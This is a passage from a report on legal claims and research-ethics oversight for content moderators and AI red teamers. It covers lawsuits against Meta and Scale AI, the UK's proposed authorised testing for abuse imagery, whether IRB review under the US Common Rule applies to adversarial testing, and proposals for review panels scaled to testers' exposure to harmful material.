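| A group of 185 moderators against Meta and its contractors, Kenya, 2023 | Unlawful redundancy and, later, mental harm | Appeal court let the case go ahead, September 2024; claimants filed medical reports, December 2024 |
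| *Schuster v. Scale AI*, US federal court, 2025 | Negligence and unfair business practices | Complaint filed, 17 January 2025 |

The Facebook settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four American states. The Verge reported at the time that each would receive at least $1,000, with more for people who had a diagnosis and up to $50,000 in damages for some. An equal split would have given each moderator about $4,600 before lawyers' fees. Facebook also agreed to provide more counselling and to change its moderation tools. Most of the moderators worked for outside contractors, so the case shows that a company can end up paying workers it didn't employ directly. But Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether Facebook owed the moderators a duty of care, so a red teamer can't cite the settlement as a legal precedent.

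The Spanish moderator instead asked a court to classify his sick leave as work-related, after the authorities had treated it as ordinary illness. Under Spanish law, an illness of this kind counts as a work accident if the work was its only cause, and the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless. The judge accepted that his work had caused the illness. But the test for causation is stricter than in a negligence claim, so a red teamer with a history of depression could lose. This type of claim also covers sick pay and benefits rather than full damages.

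According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the Kenyan cases began after an earlier investigation by Perrigo into Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, and the affected moderators also voted to form a union. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it neither operated in Kenya nor employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeal in both cases in September 2024. The ruling settled only where the claims could be heard, not whether Meta or Sama had harmed anyone, but it could matter to any tester whose vendor and client are in different countries.

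In December 2024, the claimants' lawyers filed medical reports on 144 of the 185 moderators. The *Guardian* reported that Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had found PTSD in all 144. Symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of them, mostly at least a year after they had left the job. But these moderators had joined a lawsuit and then volunteered for an examination, so the 100% rate can't be applied to moderators in general. The court will also need to consider how much of the illness came from the material and how much from losing a job in a foreign country.

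The suit against Scale AI is the closest of these cases to red teaming. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, names Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem as the other defendants. The claimants allege that the companies failed to describe the disturbing content accurately. According to Workforce Bulletin, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, some say they had to spend hours in traumatic conversations with an AI system that kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. They say that this gave them PTSD, depression and anxiety, and that they received too little warning and support. Scale AI has told AFP that it always warns workers.

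The claimants also allege moral injury and "institutional betrayal", meaning the harm done when an organisation fails to protect people who depend on it. Neither is a psychiatric diagnosis, so a court might not award damages for either alone. A judgment on either would be particularly useful to red teamers, whose worst symptom may be guilt about what they wrote, but a judgment on whether the companies owed self-employed workers a duty of care would affect many more people.

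Claims about employment status could also help injured testers indirectly. McKinney alleges that Scale AI wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors under California law. If a court agreed, the workers could qualify for a minimum wage and workers' compensation. Gazetteer SF reports another proposed class action, by Chloe Agape against Scale AI and its contracting firm HireArt. It also reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale AI, so workers can't rely on the government to bring such a case.

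### Authorised testing for child abuse images in the UK

Red teamers who test image generators can face a legal risk that moderators usually don't. In the UK it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, and wanting to check a safeguard is not normally a defence. A tester who gets a generator to produce such an image could therefore be committing a serious offence, even if testing it is her job.

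In November 2025, the British government proposed to change this through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers, who could then check whether a model produces child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented. A tester has a defence only once the provisions are in force and ministers have authorised the organisation she works for, and she should see proof of both before she starts testing.

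Authorisation would protect a tester from prosecution, but it wouldn't limit how many images she sees or pay for treatment if they make her ill. The government promised to consult experts on safeguards, including support for testers' wellbeing. It could require organisations to have exposure limits, independent counselling and cover for psychological injury before it authorises them to begin testing.

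## Whether adversarial testing should have research-ethics review

Before a study begins, universities make researchers explain to an independent committee how they will protect the people in it. Americans call this committee an institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. The system grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed syphilis in 399 poor Black men from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated after an effective treatment existed. A red teamer who spends weeks getting a model to describe child abuse might benefit from a similar review of her work. She will rarely get one, because IRBs protect the people researchers study, and her employer is studying the model.

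### The two tests in the Common Rule

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research involving people, covers a project only if it passes two tests, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out in *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020).

First, the project must be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether testing qualifies depends more on its purpose than on the activity. A university team that attacks ten chatbots to learn which kinds of safeguard fail is seeking general knowledge, unlike a developer that attacks its own chatbot to find faults it can fix. Many projects fall between these cases. UT Tyler's guidance, *Key Definitions*, leaves each IRB to decide what "generalizable" means.

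Second, the project must have a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the researcher obtains information. The researcher can obtain it through an intervention or just by communicating with the person, and must then use, study or analyse it. Obtaining private information that identifies someone also counts. Sending tasks to a crowdworker and receiving answers counts as communication, so disputes about AI testing are mostly about whether the information is about the tester.

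A project that passes both tests still needs an IRB only if the Common Rule applies to whoever runs it. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reports that virtually all American universities also apply it to studies with other funding. A private developer that takes no federal money for its tests usually doesn't need review, even if it studies people exactly as a university does. The paper also states that industry research doesn't meet the rule's definition of research, but the definition contains no exception for companies.

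The rule's definition of research also excludes authorised operational work that supports national security, so an intelligence agency could probably red-team a chatbot it plans to use without consulting an IRB.

Institutions in other countries often use similar tests. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* repeats the American definition almost word for word. A red teamer there would have the same difficulty, since the university would treat her as a research participant only if it collected information about her. Other Singaporean employers needn't follow this university's policy.

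### Five projects

| Project | Is it research? | Does anyone study the tester? | Does it need an IRB in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor tests an unreleased model for a private developer | Usually not, because the aim is to fix a product | No | No |
| The same project, with a published survey of the testers' mood | Yes, the survey is | Yes | Only if the Common Rule applies to the developer or a partner |
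| A university studies red teamers' distress | Yes | Yes | Yes, at almost any university |
| A trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology | Yes | Yes | It depends on who runs and funds it |
| A public red-teaming event | Only if the organisers want general lessons | Only if they analyse the people as well as the attacks | Usually not |

The contractor sees the same material for the same number of hours in the first two projects. She becomes a human subject in the second because the developer asks about her mood and publishes the answers so that others can learn from them. Even then, a board might review only the survey, because under the Common Rule boards must consider the risks that result from the research, and the developer would have run the tests anyway. The board could require that she be free to skip questions about her mood, but might have no authority over the six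 hours of abusive material she read beforehand.

In a university study, the researchers cause the exposure, so an ethics board can review all of it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, for example, measured how people felt before and after they drew out prejudice against their own group from an AI system. An American team that repeated the study would probably not qualify for the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which excludes tasks that researchers have reason to think participants will find offensive.

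Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and half could use only the rest of the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

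Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the trial's protocol and all amendments. Participants gave written consent, received safety training and earned an hourly wage for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They could withdraw and keep the wages they had earned, although a bonus for finishing gave them some reason to stay. They were clearly human subjects, because the trial measured what people could do with a model's help. If a developer hired an expert to ask the same model the same questions and report only its answers, the expert would not be a human subject.

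A public event such as the one at DEF CON can become research on people after it is over. Organisers who keep only the successful attacks have information about chatbots. But if a university team also records participants' ages and jobs and publishes which groups attack best, it is studying the participants and should have consulted an IRB first. It would also have to consider extra safeguards for any children who took part.

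### Information about testers and information from them

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) defends the distinction between information about workers and information that only comes from them. One of its examples shows that this distinction has little to do with danger. Researchers paid crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid a second group an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The questions were harmless, but the workers were human subjects because the researchers compared how the two groups behaved.

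In the other example, crowdworkers red-teamed a chatbot, trying to get unsafe replies out of it so that researchers could train safer chatbots. This work was much more likely to upset someone. Yet Kaushik and colleagues think the workers may not have been human subjects, since the researchers wanted to learn about the chatbot.

Researchers sometimes label data themselves and sometimes pay crowdworkers to do it. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the task belongs in the same category whoever does it, so either both groups are human subjects or neither is. They think neither is, because a researcher who labels her own data doesn't seem to be experimenting on herself, and her labels help to build a tool for the study rather than serving as evidence about her. If supplying information were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant would also be one.

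The point about laboratory assistants is convincing, but it only establishes which rules apply. Like a crowdworker, a researcher who writes abusive prompts all day may be harmed. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people outside the definition of a human subject can be at risk, and want employment and workplace-safety rules to protect them.

Shmueli and colleagues had found the distinction harder to draw a year earlier. Kaushik and colleagues overstate that paper's view when they describe it as suggesting that all such crowdworkers are human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues call the matter a grey area and warn that putting every crowdworker under an IRB could have a "chilling effect" on university research. But they also point out that work can reveal a good deal about the worker, especially when people write their own text. Many of the Korean testers based their prompts on discrimination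 they had experienced, so anyone who keeps those prompts has information about them.

Kaushik and colleagues could answer that a developer uses the prompts only to learn about its chatbot. This answer is weaker against the second part of the definition, under which obtaining identifiable private information is enough. Amazon Mechanical Turk gives researchers an ID for each worker, linked to an account with the worker's name, email address and bank details. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that a researcher who obtains the ID needs at least an initial review. Taken literally, though, their reading might also cover a research assistant's payroll records, leading to the absurd result that Kaushik and colleagues want to avoid.

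IRBs already disagree about what counts as research on people. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, but Loyola University's guidance covers almost any project that interacts with participants and publishes the data. Kaushik and colleagues want the federal Office for Human Research Protections to explain when research is "about" a person. Until it does, the same red-teaming study could need review at one university and not at another.

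They also describe a loophole that could easily apply to red-teaming data. One team could pay testers to attack a chatbot, study only the chatbot, and publish the conversations with a code number for each tester. A second team could then download the conversations and work out which testers were best at writing racist abuse. Possibly neither team would need review, because the first hasn't studied the testers and the second hasn't met or identified them. A single team that did both would need it. Researchers have already done something similar with ordinary language data, using public datasets to train models that predict which crowdworker wrote a text.

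Kaushik and colleagues would close this loophole by extending the definition of a human subject to cover cases where researchers release information as well as those where they analyse it. They also want boards to consider related studies together, so that a team can't avoid review by splitting one project into two. These changes would increase the number of studies that need review, even though Meta and Amazon, which might welcome a narrow definition, helped fund the work through grants. The changes still wouldn't help contractors whose conversations stay on a private developer's servers.

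### How evaluators classify their own testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, so the Common Rule applies to its research on people. Its ARIA programme tests AI applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers and with field testers who use them normally. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, June 2024) uses the term "human subjects" only for the field testers. Red teaming was meant to show when safeguards fail, and field testing to show how people perceive a chatbot's answers and what they intend to do next. The plan's wording fits the distinction that Kaushik and colleagues make.

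NIST later seems to have taken a broader view. In December 2024, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues promised in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that all tests with users would follow human-subject protocols, and that NIST's Research Protections Office would have to approve each test before anyone enrolled. The glossary in NIST's (2025) pilot report includes red teamers among users, which suggests that they get the same review as field testers.

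*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Red teamers tried to extract television spoilers, recipes with forbidden ingredients and false travel information. A questionnaire asked how many attacks they had tried, how much effort these took and whether they had changed their strategy. It didn't ask about distress, but the tasks were mild. NIST uses spoilers as a stand-in for dangerous information. This spares the testers from handling harmful material, but it can't show whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm.

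*NIST Human Research Protections Program* (Andrews, 2024) lists a planned study of how easy it is to understand the information sheet for field testers. Red teamers need a clear sheet at least as much, particularly if NIST moves on to more upsetting topics.

Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, classify their own work on a checklist. One item covers what risks participants faced, whether the researchers disclosed them and whether an institutional review board (IRB) approved the study. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people defending computer systems against AI, reports that Rutgers University's IRB approved it as minimal-risk research.

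Papers that use people only to label data often answer "not applicable" about ethics review. *ReasoningShield* (2025) does so because its experts only labelled text for safety, and *A$^3$Bench* (2026) does so for people who labelled videos of aggression. By the reasoning of Kaushik and colleagues, both papers are probably right about their labellers, but "not applicable" doesn't show whether the material upset anyone. *A$^3$Bench* also had 34 people answer questions about the videos. If the researchers analysed how well these people did, "not applicable" is harder to defend, even though the responses were anonymous.

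Other papers rely on the work being safe. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes its annotation as "innocuous", and *AutoRed* (2025), a paper on automated red teaming, states that its annotation posed no risk. Low risk can justify a quicker review or an exemption, but it doesn't determine whether someone is a human subject. Researchers also can't exempt themselves, because, as Shmueli and colleagues explain, the IRB or an official appointed by the institution makes that decision. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a better justification by referring to its institution's rules on paid annotation.

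Few language-technology researchers used to mention ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading conferences in the field between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 mentioned IRB approval or an exemption.

### What a board could add

A research-ethics board would bring in someone who has no deadline to meet and no stake in the results. At present, the people who design the tasks often guess how much harmful content workers can take, and some have ignored complaints. A board can require them to justify the exposure before anyone starts, and refuse approval if they can't.

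The Common Rule also defines research as "minimal risk" if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Shmueli and colleagues think labelling disturbing material may exceed this limit. They consider harm less likely when people write text than when they label it, but their main example is writing stories about pictures, not prompts that ask for abuse. Spending an afternoon writing as a child abuser surely exceeds the limit, since hardly anyone does this in daily life.

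A review beforehand could also catch problems that employers otherwise learn about only after workers are harmed. Shmueli and colleagues cite a report from 2000 on people who annotated broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that supplies language data. The consortium arranged activities to relieve stress after some annotators felt overwhelmed or had nightmares about the task, risks that a review board could have asked about before the work began.

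Participants in approved research can normally leave without penalty, but many testers can't. Ethics boards must also ensure that studies include extra safeguards for people who are especially vulnerable to pressure, including the economically disadvantaged. Many data workers would qualify. A board might therefore reject a rule that testers earn nothing unless they break the model.

### Problems with using IRBs for routine testing

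The first problem with review is delay. If a developer has three weeks to test a model and a board meets once a month, the developer must postpone the release or test less. Testing less would protect the red teamers but put the public at greater risk. But a board could approve a testing programme in advance, with named topics and exposure limits, and then review only changes. Review can also allow changes to a project already under way. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues added a lower passing threshold for the first task so that more participants could continue, and Advarra approved that amendment like the others.

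Boards may also lack relevant expertise. A board that usually reviews drug trials may not realise how much more distressing a model's output could become when testers switch from text to video. It could ask an experienced red teamer for advice, and a psychologist would be just as useful, since the board is judging how the work affects people. But no adviser could give the board a safe exposure limit, because nobody has established one.

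Research-ethics review is harder to adapt to continuing employment. An employee has to keep returning to the work after a study would have ended, and the right to withdraw gives her little protection if she must resign to use it. Treating her job as research could even weaken her position, because her employer might use her signed consent to excuse its failure to make the work safer.

An institutional review board (IRB) can suspend a study, but it can't order an employer to pay for treatment. Shmueli and colleagues note that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974, but also that IRBs' effectiveness is hard to assess. Red teamers would therefore gain less from an IRB's approval than from sick pay and a limit on their hours.

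### Workplace safety rules

A workplace risk assessment has an advantage over an IRB because it covers the work whether or not it is research. In the European Union, employers must assess risks to their workers' physical and mental health. An employer there should treat harmful output as it would noise or chemicals, and update the assessment as the work changes.

American law gives testers less protection. Where no specific safety standard applies, employers' general duty covers only hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so nightmares and guilt are unlikely to qualify. The duty also doesn't extend to independent contractors, which excludes many crowdworkers. Kaushik and colleagues are right that labour and safety rules suit this work better than research ethics does, but the American rules would have to change before testers could rely on them.

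### Company boards and conference rules

A company can set up its own ethics board, which will know the work and can meet quickly. TaskUs had such a board, chaired by an outside academic, when its researchers studied its resilience programme. According to *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, the board gave the study a written exemption from review because it was a secondary analysis of data without names.

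This reason is weak because "secondary analysis" usually means using data collected for some other purpose, such as medical records. The TaskUs researchers surveyed the moderators themselves, and the paper states that they gathered the data purely for research. Its ethics statement doesn't mention any earlier review of the surveys. Kaushik and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a project avoids review because its researchers treat collection and analysis as separate steps.

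The moderators still had important protections, since they gave written consent, could withdraw without penalty and received contact details for help. Filling in a questionnaire also probably carried little risk, so an independent board might well have allowed the study with few changes. But TaskUs had a commercial interest in the result, and its own board decided the study needed no closer review. An outside chair helps only if the company can't overrule them or replace them for being inconvenient.

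Conference rules can reach private companies that no IRB supervises, because many of these companies want to publish. The rules can also protect workers who don't count as human subjects. The NeurIPS code of ethics requires researchers to pay people who collect or label data at least the minimum wage, whether or not anyone studies them. The conference could also ask how many hours of harmful material people saw, whether they could refuse it and what support they had. Asking this separately would stop researchers from answering "not applicable" when they mean only that they didn't study their workers.

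Even so, conference reviewers learn about the testing only after it is done, and they depend on what researchers choose to tell them. Rejecting a paper can't undo any harm to testers from what they have already read. Most commercial testing never becomes a conference paper.

### Matching the review to the risk

Researchers can follow good practice without formal review. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports that its author's institution doesn't require IRB approval for low-risk rating studies. The raters, who read short research briefs, were still told beforehand what the risks were and that participation was voluntary. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends following IRB practices even where no IRB has authority. It also advises warning people about offensive content and considering extra pay for risky work.

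The best arrangement for red teaming would extend this idea and base the level of review on what testers will see and do. A project that tests a chatbot for television spoilers would need only a short checklist. If testers will see a few hours of insults or mild sexual content, one person from outside the project could check the warnings, the exposure limit and the opt-out within a day or two. Projects that expose testers to weeks of material involving child abuse, suicide or graphic violence should go to a small panel that includes a clinician and an experienced tester, as should any project that asks people to get an AI system to express hatred of their own group.

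The panel should approve the work before it starts and review it again if the topic or medium changes. It should also see anonymous reports of distress and be able to stop the testing. Studies of the testers themselves would still go to an IRB, which could use the panel's assessment.

No law in the United States requires such a panel for ordinary commercial testing, so developers would have to set it up voluntarily or write it into their contracts with vendors. They would also have to pay for it, which gives panel members a reason to approve too much. Fixed terms for members, a fee that doesn't depend on the decision and a published count of refusals would reduce that pressure. A vendor could still break the conditions after approval, so testers need a way to contact the panel without going through their manager.
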